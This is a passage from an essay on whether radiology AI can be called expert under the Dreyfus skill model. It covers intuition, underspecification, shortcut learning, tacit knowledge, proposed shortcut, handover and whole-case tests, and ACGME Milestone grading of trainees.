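A hospital can count how often each of its radiologists has reported a given condition on a given type of scan, and classify the common combinations as normal for that radiologist before any test begins. In a test modeled on Kaplan's chess experiment, radiologists would read common and rare cases while adding numbers, and read similar cases without the distraction. If they read normal cases without deliberating, the adding should reduce accuracy on rare cases but barely affect it on common ones. An equal drop on both would be evidence against the Dreyfus model.

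None of the experiments on radiologists described so far does this. The gain from unlimited viewing time comes closest, since many of the films were presumably ordinary. But Rousse and Dreyfus need not count eye movements as deliberation, because they think that experts, like hunting animals, can redirect themselves without deciding to. The planning that Lesgold's group reported looks more like deliberation. But if it came from asking people to explain their thinking, the Dreyfuses could reply that the request itself made skilled readers think analytically.

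Radiologists clearly learn to recognise whole images quickly, and this explains much of what they can do. The stronger claim that they make no decisions about normal cases remains unproven. Working radiologists seem to need slower reasoning as well. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of radiologists' mistakes, describes them switching constantly between instant pattern recognition and slower reasoning, which they use when they do not recognise the pattern.

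### When to trust an intuition

The Dreyfus model describes how intuition feels and when it develops, but gives no reliable way to tell good intuitions from bad ones. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders' successful snap decisions, took up that question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both saw intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings up something stored in memory. Whether the intuition is good depends on two conditions.

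- The environment must contain regular cues, so that what a person sees now is linked dependably to what is true or will happen.
- The person must have had a chance to learn the cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

Chess meets both conditions, and so does much of nursing and firefighting. Picking individual shares doesn't meet the first. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is not a reliable sign of good intuition, because people with worthless intuitions can feel as sure as people with excellent ones. They also use an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth to show how feedback can mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

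Radiology meets the first condition reasonably well. Chest films and mammograms contain real signs of disease, including some that radiologists pick up without being able to point to them. But radiologists with unlimited viewing time still missed 26% of subtle lung cancers, and some of those cancers may not be visible enough on a chest film for anyone to find reliably.

Lack of feedback is a much bigger problem. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), compares radiologists with anaesthetists, who see the effects of their actions within minutes. Radiologists learn little about whether their diagnoses were right, and even less about the diseases they failed to notice.

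Radiologists get lopsided feedback from screening. Those in Evans and colleagues' first experiment had each read about 7,650 cases in the previous year. Evans and colleagues also report that in North America, typically about 0.3% of women screened have cancer, about 10% are recalled, and 20–30% of cancers are missed. At those rates, one of these radiologists would see about 23 cancers a year and catch 16 to 18 of them. She would also recall nearly 750 healthy women. If the hospital tells her the results, she hears about all these recalls within weeks. The five to seven cancers she missed are found a year or more later, perhaps at another hospital, and she may never hear of them.

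A radiologist learning from this feedback would hear about far more false alarms than misses. That could teach her to call back fewer women, and she couldn't tell from her daily work whether she had gone too far. Some health services try to correct for this. Britain's breast screening programme has its readers work through PERFORMS, sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes, so that they can check their answers.

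Trainees are better off in one respect, because a senior radiologist checks and corrects their reports, often the same day. But they learn only whether they agree with the senior radiologist, who may have had no more feedback on that kind of case than they have. Kundel, in *How To Minimize Perceptual Error and Maximize Expertise in Medical Imaging*, estimated that perception accounts for about half of the errors radiologists make with adequate equipment, and a senior radiologist who did not see something cannot correct a trainee for missing it.

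Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who have real skill in some of their tasks and little in others. By their conditions for skilled intuition, radiologists should be most reliable where confirmation comes quickly, as with a misplaced feeding tube, which ward staff will soon move before requesting another film. Radiologists' intuitions should be least reliable for a faint early cancer whose outcome takes years to emerge. An experienced radiologist's reading is therefore a sensible reference standard for software that checks feeding tubes. For early cancer, the assessor needs to compare both the radiologist and the software with what later happened to the patient.

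## Is working without explicit rules a sign of expertise?

Radiologists recognise many films without being able to say how they do it. A neural network seems to do something similar, since nobody gives it a definition of a collapsed lung and nobody can read one off its weights. The resemblance suggests a short argument for treating accurate software as expert:

1. Experts act without explicit rules.
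2. Neural networks act without explicit rules.
3. A network that is as accurate as an expert is therefore an intuitive expert.

*TACIT* (2026) makes a similar argument in earnest. It describes a network that turns a picture of an unsolved maze into one of the solution, and holds that the network "knows how to solve mazes" although its knowledge exists only as learned numbers. The solution appears abruptly, about 70% of the way through the process, which the paper compares to Polanyi's subsidiary knowledge coming into focus. But the abruptness shows only when the output changed. Simple mazes can also be solved by written methods, such as blocking off dead ends until only the route remains, so the network's lack of a stated method is a result of how its developers trained it and is little evidence about the skill.

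Working without explicit rules does not show expertise. The people in Polanyi's example learned to anticipate electric shocks without using any rule they could state, and they were not experts. The premise that experts work without rules is also doubtful, because the Dreyfuses limit it to normal cases, and nobody has shown that radiologists do without reasoning even in those.

Networks work without explicit rules in the sense that nobody writes rules for them, but a network could still contain something that works like a rule. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus discuss a network built by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. Some of its units roughly matched categories that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing that anyone could name.

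A defender of the argument might reply that a system is an expert if it works without rules and also gets the right answers. The best reasons to doubt this come from what the Dreyfuses wrote about machines.

### The case against expert systems

The Dreyfuses first attacked a different technology, the expert system, which applies rules that its builders have collected by interviewing experts. MYCIN, for example, took blood test results and suggested which disease was responsible. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading advocate of these systems, thought that with practice experts stop being aware of their rules but keep following them, as we do when we tie our shoes, so the builder only has to help the expert recall them.

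The Dreyfuses answered Feigenbaum in their book *Mind Over Machine* and in a chapter of the same year (Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986), in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*). In their account, experience gradually replaces a learner's rules with responses to thousands of kinds of situation, so an expert who has to state rules goes back to the ones she learned at school. A program that applies those rules is using a beginner's method very fast, and a later version of *From Socrates to Expert Systems* concludes that such systems are "at best competent". The Dreyfuses found support in Feigenbaum's complaint that experts kept rejecting the rules he proposed, because anyone who had seen enough patients knew of exceptions. He worried that knowledge would turn into "ten thousand special cases", which is what the Dreyfuses thought it was.

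Their medical evidence is weaker than their argument. *Mindless Machines* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1984) cites a test of Internist-I, a general diagnostic program, on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program missed 18 diagnoses, clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8. The Dreyfuses conclude that such programs do better than beginners but cannot rival experts. But the test included no beginners, and a difference of three diagnoses in 43 is too small to show that the hospital's clinicians are better than the program.

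They also predicted that "no program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, although it played nothing like a human expert. It combined rules for judging positions, some of which a grandmaster had helped to tune, with a search of around 200 million positions a second. The Dreyfuses had inferred a limit on a machine's performance from how it worked, and in chess they were wrong. Inferring that a machine is an expert because it works without explicit rules is just as risky.

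### Four accounts of the skilled worker

By the early 1990s, neural networks were back in favour after two decades of neglect. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) wrote that their stage model had "cried out for connectionist implementation", meaning that networks seemed the natural way to build it, but they were still pessimistic. They asked how people such as surgeons, teachers and managers cope with situations that are similar but not identical to earlier ones, and compared four answers.

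| What guides the experienced worker | The machine it suggests | The Dreyfuses' view |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious reasoning from a theory of the field | An expert system | Implausible, though "not provably mistaken": experts are too quick, expert systems fall short of them, and networks manage without a theory |
| Brain changes from trial and error alone, as in manual work | A network that starts blank and learns from cases | Training does not settle how the network will respond to new cases |
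| Tens of thousands of separately stored cases | A program that looks up the most similar cases | Nobody knows how to measure similarity or combine conflicting cases, and brains do not seem to store cases separately |
| Brain changes from experience that build on earlier formal teaching | A network that learns concepts first and cases afterwards | Their own account, though nobody knew how to build the machine |

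Radiology AI that learns from images and labels is closest to the blank network. The Dreyfuses worried that a blank network might generalise over the wrong thing, and that two such networks might generalise differently.

### The tank story

They illustrated the first worry with what they called a "legend". The army trained a network to tell pictures of woods with partly hidden tanks from pictures of the same woods without them. It also did well on pictures the researchers had held back from the same sets, but it failed completely on new pictures they took later. Someone eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

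The story of the neural network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned some other giveaway in the photographs probably isn't true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ on the decade, the country and whether the giveaway was cloud, the time of day or the way the film was developed. The story most likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have checked whether it had. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a 1992 book without calling it a legend. Networks have used such giveaways in real cases, including in radiology, where *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* found that networks did not rely on signs of the disease alone.

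The philosophical point the Dreyfuses drew from the story doesn't depend on its being true. A network generalises when it gives the same answer to new inputs of the same type, but its training examples don't determine what counts as the same type. In the story, the network grouped pictures by sunlight, and that grouping fitted the training pictures just as well as the one the researchers intended did.

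They concluded from this that a network must resemble a human brain in its structure, starting connections and socialisation to share our sense of a reasonable generalisation. They had gone further in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* and suggested that it would need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. Designers can restrict a network to generalisations they approve of, but the Dreyfuses argued that it then shows only the designers' intelligence and cannot adapt to other contexts.

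The example does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers could have solved the problem by photographing tanks in both kinds of weather, without giving the network a body. A person who saw the same pictures in two piles, without knowing the task was about tanks, might also have labeled the piles "sunny" and "cloudy". People usually know what the sorting is for, and the network lacked that knowledge. Still, no finite set of pictures rules out every unintended cue, and developers can only remove the ones they think of.

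### Networks that agree until conditions change

The Dreyfuses' second worry was that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of correctly learned cases do not determine them. Two networks might therefore agree on all the training cases while "differing completely in their responses to new inputs", because of details such as their starting weights.

A tiny version of the tank network shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes

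score = *at* + *bs*

where *t* is 1 if there is a tank and 0 if not, *s* is 1 if the sun is out and 0 if not, and *a* and *b* are its weights. A score above 0.5 means "tank". In the training pictures every tank is in sunshine and every picture without a tank is cloudy, so the scores are perfect whenever *a* + *b* = 1. Because *t* and *s* are always equal, each step of training changes both weights by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at its random starting value.

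If *a* starts at 0.5 and *b* at 0, training ends with *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25. If the starting values are swapped, so are the final ones. Both networks correctly classify every picture taken on those two days, including those not used in training. On a cloudy day with a tank, the score is just *a*. The network with *a* = 0.75 detects the tank and the one with *a* = 0.25 misses it.

This is now called underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different networks that do equally well on new data from the usual source. They trained 50 networks to classify everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. On new photographs of the familiar kind, the networks averaged 75.9%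 correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its score on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical imaging. They made ten versions of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in their random starting weights at the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from the new camera (287, against 3,712) did not explain this. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is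 right) on the four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between versions within some skin types, but the variation seemed unlikely to be due to chance in only one of them.

The Dreyfuses were right that training leaves much of a network's behavior undetermined, but wrong to expect trained networks to disagree on new cases in general. The networks in these experiments scored almost the same on new cases from the usual source, but their scores diverged when the camera or the image quality changed. This is a bigger problem for someone relying on a benchmark than general disagreement would be, because passing a test on new images from the developer's usual hospitals may give no indication of how a network will behave elsewhere.

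D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which a misleading cue improves accuracy on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they thought were cancerous, so training on the photographs pushed any network to use the ink, because doing so improved its accuracy. With underspecification, the genuine sign and the misleading cue work equally well, and chance decides which one a network uses. An assessor should therefore treat a retrained product as a new system, even if the vendor used the same data and training procedure and the benchmark score hasn't changed.

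Newer studies show that both the seed and other factors can strongly affect a model's performance. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* reports four training runs with different seeds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference grades and 0 is chance, the runs averaged 0.88 on the home collection of retinal photographs and 0.41 on an outside one. On the outside collection, the runs caught between 16% and 35% of patients whose disease needed a specialist, so the best run caught about twice as many as the worst, but all four did badly. The average fall in agreement was about eight times the standard deviation between runs, so the change of data mattered much more than the seed.

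The paper reports that the study's main run was the best of the four on the outside collection. In 1992 the Dreyfuses complained that the success stories of the time came from training many networks and publicising the one that did best on extra test cases.

Seeds can also make comparisons between products unreliable. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems that outline brain tumours on scans from Africa. For the tumour core, changing only the detector's seed made as much difference as changing systems, so a single training run was not enough to tell which system was better. For the whole tumour, the seed made much less difference than the choice of system.

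*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined five kinds of medical image, including CT scans, ultrasounds and X-rays, and found that equally accurate networks gave some patients conflicting results. Larger, more accurate networks conflicted less, as did groups of networks that gave no answer when their members disagreed. These groups were also more accurate.

### Why human experts agree

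The Dreyfuses observed that human experts tend to agree, even though they start with different brains and meet different cases in a different order. The idea that skill comes from trial and error alone cannot explain this agreement, which they attributed to schooling. Future experts in a field learn the same theory, so they learn to notice the same considerations and weigh them in similar ways. Experience with cases then modifies brains that are already alike. Experts stop using the rules, but the rules have a lasting effect that keeps experts from responding to a case in totally different ways.

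This is a reasonable hypothesis, though the 1992 paper contains no measurements of how much experts agree. Nodine and Mello-Thoms found that radiologists who have read similar numbers of images can perform very differently. People can also agree because they share things other than formal teaching. Most of us agree about which animals are dogs without having learned any theory of dogs, presumably because we have similar eyes and brains and grew up among people who used the word in the same way.

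Agreement between networks is a poor guide to skill. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measured how far the internal representations of 18 public models grouped the same chest X-rays together. Models that agreed more with the others were no more accurate. Three models developed for medical images were among the four that agreed least with the rest and also among the four most accurate. Their AUCs were 0.758 to 0.794, against 0.725 to 0.781 for the other models. Networks trained on overlapping data could also agree because they have learned the same shortcut.

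The Dreyfuses proposed that network builders copy the student's path, giving a network the concepts of a field first and experience of cases afterwards. They thought this would be immensely difficult, because a concept such as a chess player's idea of a weak king's side has no precise definition and may be whatever the brain's responses to many such positions have in common. The designer would therefore have to reproduce the way concepts emerge from examples before the main training, and nobody knew how brains do that.

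Current general models are trained in a loosely similar order. MedGemma, for example, builds on a language model that was trained on a vast amount of general text before its medical training. But models with the same start can still diverge, as the ten retinal networks of D'Amour and colleagues did on the new camera. All ten began from the same network, which had already been trained on everyday photographs. This only partly tests the Dreyfuses' idea, since everyday photographs are no substitute for lessons on the eye.

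They also found, more encouragingly, that thirty larger networks that started from the same, much more extensive pretraining varied by 0.8 percentage points on the pixelated pictures, compared with 2.4 for the networks trained from scratch. The larger networks also had a different design, so the shared start may not explain the smaller variation.

### Expertise in isolated domains

The Dreyfuses concede at the end of their 1992 paper that networks might one day produce "artificial expertise in isolated domains", such as chess, where human needs and social behaviour matter little. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero outplayed one of the strongest chess programs after learning only from games against itself. It was given the rules of chess but no human concepts such as a weak king's side, so the Dreyfuses were right that networks could achieve such expertise but wrong that they would need those concepts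 first.

Chess is more isolated than radiology and gives much clearer feedback. Flagging a collapsed lung on a chest film comes close to an isolated task, so under the Dreyfuses' concession a network could be expert at it. Writing the full report requires knowing why the doctor ordered the film and what will happen to the patient next. An assessor can therefore accept that a system is expert at detecting a single finding, if the tests support it, without accepting that it is an expert radiologist.

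The Dreyfuses thought the better use of computers was to improve human intuition. They warned that new information from a computer can make experts worse at first, because the experts fall back on rules to use it. They wanted research to identify which facts and displays improve experts' intuition after enough practice.

### What kind of tacit knowledge could a network have?

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argues that "tacit knowledge" covers three different things. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) summarise his scheme and four other theories of tacit knowledge in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*.

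- **Relational** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has done so. In radiology it might be the night staff's knowledge that one portable machine leaves a faint line on its films.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like a cyclist's balance. People can't acquire it from a description, but a machine can reproduce it. An eye for slightly smudged blood vessels is a plausible example.
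- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. A radiologist knows which harmless findings her colleagues leave out of a report, and how a particular surgeon will react to the words "cannot exclude". Collins does not expect machines to have this kind in the foreseeable future.

A good classifier arguably has a machine version of somatic knowledge. It can pick up relational knowledge that leaves a trace in the films. It gets collective knowledge only second-hand, through labels that record what radiologists counted as an enlarged heart when they wrote their reports. If radiologists change what they count as enlarged, someone has to relabel the films and retrain the network.

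Language models are a harder case, because text records much of what members of a community say to each other. Chuma and colleagues find no collective knowledge in their own system, but that system is a specialised computer memory, so we can infer little about language models from this result. They use "tacit" for information that affects what a system retrieves and infers but that the system could not state, and they leave aside whether a machine can be a knower in Polanyi's personal sense.

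Collins (1996) also disagreed with Hubert Dreyfus. In *Embedded or embodied?*, a review of Dreyfus's book on what computers still can't do, he accepted Dreyfus's predictions but found serious faults in the theory behind them. One was that Dreyfus did not apply to science, technology and mathematics the criticism he made of other fields. If technical fields also rest on shared practice, no field is completely isolated. Even the rule that a heart is enlarged when it takes up more than half the width of the chest is a convention that radiologists maintain and could revise.

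Some philosophers credit language models with tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, which fits cases such as a speaker's unstated knowledge of grammar. The definition requires that a system's internal states stand for something, that they have a structure that determines their effects, and that where one rule covers many cases, a single internal cause is at work in all of them. Davies denied that neural networks meet these conditions, but Budding argues that language models can because of features of their design.

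If Budding is right, that would not support the argument that networks are intuitive experts. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is something like an unstated rule that operates inside the system. This is close to Feigenbaum's idea that experts keep using rules without being aware of them, which the Dreyfuses rejected. A network could have tacit knowledge in this sense without any of the intuition that the Dreyfus model attributes to experts.

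### Systems that write out their reasoning

Some recent systems, including radiology models such as NV-Reason, write out long reasoning before they answer. In the 1980s, step-by-step reasoning was the strength of rule-based programs, and the Dreyfuses noted that networks were poor at it. A network that reasons in writing can look like a competent performer, who chooses a perspective and works through its consequences. A simple reading of the stage model would therefore rank it below a system that answers immediately.

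This reading leaves out the Dreyfuses' view that experts also deliberate, often to test an intuition they already have. The later version of *From Socrates to Expert Systems* calls this "deliberative rationality", as opposed to the "calculative rationality" of the first three stages. In a paper that discusses medical expertise, Dreyfus and Dreyfus add that this deliberation is meant to improve intuition, not replace it.

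Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) give an example from *Mind Over Machine* in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. A chess master senses an opportunity in a position and works through sequences of moves, but judges the resulting positions intuitively. The book calls this putting "calculation in the service of intuition".

A model that writes out its reasoning could therefore be competent, proficient or expert, and an assessor has to test how the reasoning affects its answers. If the model gets common cases right when it has to answer immediately, and reasoning mostly corrects its answers on unusual ones, it fits the Dreyfuses' description of an expert. If it needs the reasoning even for routine films, it is more like a competent performer. If its answers stay the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning is not evidence of any stage.

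A well-written explanation is poor evidence of expertise. The Dreyfuses describe a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain that a particular gun fired the one in evidence. A court wants him to explain this by linking individual marks with rules, but he didn't reach his conclusion that way, and lawyers come to prefer witnesses who are good at such explanations. Developers who reward a model for reasoning that graders find convincing could likewise favour good explanations over good judgement. This doesn't settle whether experts should have to explain their judgements.

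The network also produces the written steps, so they do not follow explicit rules any more than its immediate answers do. Chuma and colleagues draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's view that reasoning is a kind of intuition about reasons. On this view, a model that writes out its reasoning has learned a further skill, which could depend on shortcuts of its own.

In some fields an exact check can catch the errors. Chuma and colleagues describe a line of systems, from the Go program AlphaGo to the theorem prover AlphaProof, in which a network proposes steps and an exact test checks the result. They also mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The AI model Fable helped find the counterexample, which became public in July 2026 and can be verified with a brief calculation. Most findings on a chest film have no such exact check.

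## Turning the stages into tests a machine can take

Without an exact check, an assessor has to choose films carefully and see how the system's answers change. The Dreyfus table suggests what to vary. Its four columns (components, perspective, action and commitment) mostly describe what a performer experiences, so the assessor first has to find the part of each that shows in behaviour.

Fulbright (2022) takes a similar approach in *The Expertise Level*. He lists twelve skills of an expert, such as perceiving, applying and evaluating, without specifying how anyone performs them, so one list can cover both people and machines. The principle is sound, but a list that also includes teaching and creating is too general to help a hospital choose films for a test.

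### What shows in each column

Radiologists can say which components they noticed, such as smudged blood vessels, but a classifier returns only a score. An assessor can test what the classifier uses by editing one element out of a film and checking whether the score changes. If removing a chest drain lowers the score for a collapsed lung, the system was using the drain. Editing can leave traces that affect the score, so a fair test includes a second edit of the same size in an area irrelevant to the diagnosis.

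A useful test for a machine is whether the elements that change its answer are signs of the disease. The distinction between context-free features and situational aspects doesn't apply to software, because it depends on what a person can recognise before entering the field, and a network that starts blank can recognise nothing.

Perspective is harder to observe. To a proficient radiologist, a film looks like heart failure, and no test can show whether a machine has that experience. But perspective also makes the importance of one element depend on the others, and a test can measure that. A heart that takes up 55% of the chest's width suggests enlargement on a standard film, but much less strongly on a bedside film, because the portable machine magnifies the heart.

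An assessor could therefore collect films of narrow and wide hearts from both kinds of machine. Suppose the system's average score for heart enlargement is 0.1 on films of narrow hearts from either machine. If the score rises to 0.8 for wide hearts on standard films but only to 0.3 on bedside films, the system is taking the machine into account. If it rises to 0.8 on both, the system is behaving like a novice following a rule. The result can't show whether the system chose a perspective, as a competent performer does, or whether the perspective simply occurred to it, as happens with a proficient one.

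The action column separates analytic choices from intuitive ones. Speed is a clue to the difference in people, as it was in Kaplan's chess games, but not in a typical classifier, which does the same amount of arithmetic on every film, easy or hard. A fairer test is to sort cases beforehand into normal and unusual ones and check whether the system treats the unusual ones differently.

Commitment is the hardest column to turn into a test. Stuart Dreyfus defines it as how immersed the learner is in understanding a situation, deciding what to do and living with the outcome. He repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at reaching their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning.

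In the Dreyfuses' account, involvement helps people learn because joy and remorse strengthen the perspectives that worked and inhibit the ones that failed. Software training does part of this by using a loss formula to adjust a network's weights after errors. An assessor can check whether a vendor's next version does better on the kinds of film that the last one got wrong. But a product that stays fixed after installation doesn't learn from the hospital's films.

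There is no known test for the experience of caring about a patient. A language model's statement that it regrets a missed cancer is little evidence of caring, because the model learned to write from people who express regret. Nobody measures the experience directly in trainees either, and supervisors infer it from conduct. The assessor should leave this column blank for a machine and not count the blank as a failure. Anyone who accepts Rousse and Dreyfus's claim that proficiency requires involvement will interpret a good result as expert performance, but not as expertise.

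### Three questions

What remains observable comes down to three questions:

1. Does the system respond to the disease and not to a shortcut?
2. Does it notice when a case is not normal, and then fall back on a more careful method or hand the case to a human?
3. Does it judge the whole clinical situation, and revise that judgement when the facts change?

| Test | What the assessor varies | Expected of an expert | Expected of a brittle pattern matcher |
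|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut test | The sign of disease and, separately, a cue that only accompanies it | The answer follows the sign and ignores the cue | The answer follows the cue |
| Handover test | How familiar the case is | Confidence drops on unusual cases, which get more careful work or go to a human | Confidence stays high while accuracy falls |
| Whole-case test | The patient's history, earlier films or the reason for the scan | The report changes when a new fact matters and stays the same when it doesn't | The report never changes, or changes with irrelevant facts |

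An invented example shows why the shortcut test is necessary. Suppose 80 of 100 films with a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, as do 2 of 100 films without a collapsed lung. A program that detects only drains would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. But it would miss every untreated patient, and those are the patients who need the alert.

The handover test has to measure both how many films a system hands over and how many errors it makes on the rest, since a system that hands over every film never makes a mistake. Suppose a system would get 50 of 1,000 films wrong, and it hands over 100. If it picked those 100 at random, they would include about 5 of its errors. If they include 30, the system can identify some of the films it is likely to get wrong, and the error rate on the 900 it keeps falls from 5% to 2.2%. The assessor also has to know which cases are normal for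 the system, meaning the combinations of disease, scanner and patient group that were common in its training data. The test is therefore much harder to run if the vendor won't describe those data.

Radiologists would not get a perfect score on this test either, as the missed breast mass in Williams's experiment suggests. A fair evaluation would compare the AI with radiologists reading the same cases under the same instructions.

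The whole-case test keeps the film the same and varies the facts about the patient. A white patch in the lung of a 30-year-old with three days of fever probably calls for treatment and perhaps a later film. The same patch in a heavy smoker who has been losing weight for months calls for a CT scan soon. If a film from five years earlier shows the same patch, unchanged, the scan is less urgent. An irrelevant fact, such as the day of the week, should not affect the recommendation.

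Rousse and Dreyfus describe the same ability in a baseball outfielder. As he runs to catch a ball, he sees that it will carry too far and at once turns his attention to the wall and the runners on base, which had not mattered a moment earlier. Competent performers often fail to switch like this, so revision is the best available sign that a system has got past the competent stage. A classifier that receives only the image cannot take the whole-case test. American hospitals use a "Not Yet Assessable" box for such situations on the form that grades trainee radiologists.

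### Machines can skip stages

People go through the stages roughly in order. Rousse and Dreyfus accept that a talented musician may start by tinkering and learn the rules later, but they don't think a novice can jump straight to competence. A radiologist who can tell a collapsed lobe from pneumonia can therefore also tell a rib from a wire, so hospitals don't need to test the simpler skill.

A network can learn skills in any order that its training data and loss function favour. One trained on thousands of labelled images of collapsed lungs may spot them as reliably as an expert, yet be no better than a novice at noticing a feeding tube in the airway. Language models can also reverse the human order by writing good prose before they can read a film. In trainees, good prose probably goes with experience. ACGME's *Supplemental Guide for Diagnostic Radiology* helps supervisors grade trainees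 on five levels, and one of its examples of level-three work is a report that reaches the right conclusion but needs its grammar corrected.

This makes a single overall grade misleading. A system could average 90% across ten findings by getting 90% of cases right for each, or by getting every case right for eight findings and guessing at the other two. Real systems are uneven too. At other hospitals, the Thai classifier was much worse than its average at detecting partial collapse of the lung.

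The assessor should grade each finding separately, on each type of scanner and for each important group of patients. The weakest grade among the tasks the hospital will rely on should count for more than the average. Separate grading takes many films. With 100 diseased films, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and testing ten findings on three types of scanner at that precision would need 3,000 diseased films.

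### Grading trainee radiologists by stage

Medical educators already use the Dreyfus model to grade people. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits the programmes that train American doctors as specialists. Twice a year, each programme rates its trainees, called residents, on a set of skills known as the Milestones, each with five levels. ACGME describes the Dreyfus model as the foundation of the Milestones, and UConn Health (2026), a teaching centre in Connecticut, matches each level to a Dreyfus stage. Two of the skills in ACGME's *Diagnostic Radiology Milestones* (2019) are as follows.

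| Level | Dreyfus stage | Image interpretation | Clinical consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novice | Identifies the main findings | Finds relevant information in the patient's record |
| 2 | Advanced beginner | Adds secondary and critical findings and lists possible diagnoses | Handles routine and emergency questions with help |
| 3 | Competent | Ranks the possible diagnoses and recommends what to do | Handles complex questions with help |
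| 4 | Proficient | Gives a single diagnosis, with advice from current guidelines where appropriate | Works independently, weighing costs, risks and benefits |
| 5 | Expert | Works at the level of a subspecialist | Works at the level of a subspecialist |

The levels keep the names of the stages but little of their content. Residents move up by doing harder work with less help, whether they reason their way to a diagnosis or see it at once. An assessor could easily apply such levels to software, but the result may be misleading. Choosing a level implies that the resident also meets the levels below it, which may not be true of software. A general model could do Level 4 work on a film, giving a single diagnosis and citing the right guideline, after failing at the Level 1 work of identifying the main finding.

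ACGME designed the Milestones only for residents in its accredited programmes and warns against wider use. It also doesn't want anyone to use them as the sole basis for high-stakes decisions such as certification. Level 4 is the goal for graduation, and Level 5 describes an "expert resident". In an earlier version, ACGME (2018) suggested that Level 5 might describe a doctor with several years in practice and expected only a few exceptional residents to reach it.

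### How reliable are the grades?

Supervisors often seem to grade residents on an overall impression. In one anaesthesiology programme, on average 51% of evaluations gave the resident the same score for every skill (*Analysis of Milestone-based End-of-rotation Evaluations for Ten Residents*). Natesan, Batley and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in measuring ACGME competencies*, cite earlier findings that physicians often base such ratings on a single criterion. In emergency medicine, *Direct Observation Assessment of Milestones* tested a checklist that copied the Milestones almost word for word, and the ratings were still unreliable. If supervisors can't rate the skills separately, a profile with a grade for each skill contains less information than it seems to.

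Some evidence supports the Milestones. *Correlations among evaluation systems of US internal medicine residents* (Hussaini and Milligan, 2016) summarises a comparison with an older rating scale that covered 21,284 residents. Ratings differed more between years of training on the Milestones than on the older scale, as they should on a scale of development. However, supervisors usually know a resident's year and that Level 4 is the target for graduation, so some of the difference may reflect their expectations.

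*Dreyfus scale-based feedback increased medical students' satisfaction* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a form tried in Taiwan that rated students from novice to expert. It replaced a form that rated them from poor to excellent. The new form's internal consistency, or how closely its items rise and fall together, was 0.82, against 0.79 for the old form. But the new form had ten items and the old one six, and longer forms tend to have higher internal consistency. By the standard formula, lengthening the old form to ten similar items would have raised its consistency to about 0.86, so the Dreyfus labels did not make the ratings more consistent.

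Evidence from radiology is limited. *Attending Reviews of Residents Correlate with ABR Qualifying (Core) Examination Failure* (2022) reports that, at one institution, residents with lower ratings from senior radiologists were more likely to fail a national exam. Eight of the 42 residents in the study failed.

The largest study of patients, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024), followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Doctors with high Milestone ratings had no better results than those with low ones. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is about three deaths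 per 1,000 stays. The study could not show that exam knowledge caused the difference, and Gray works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which runs the exam.

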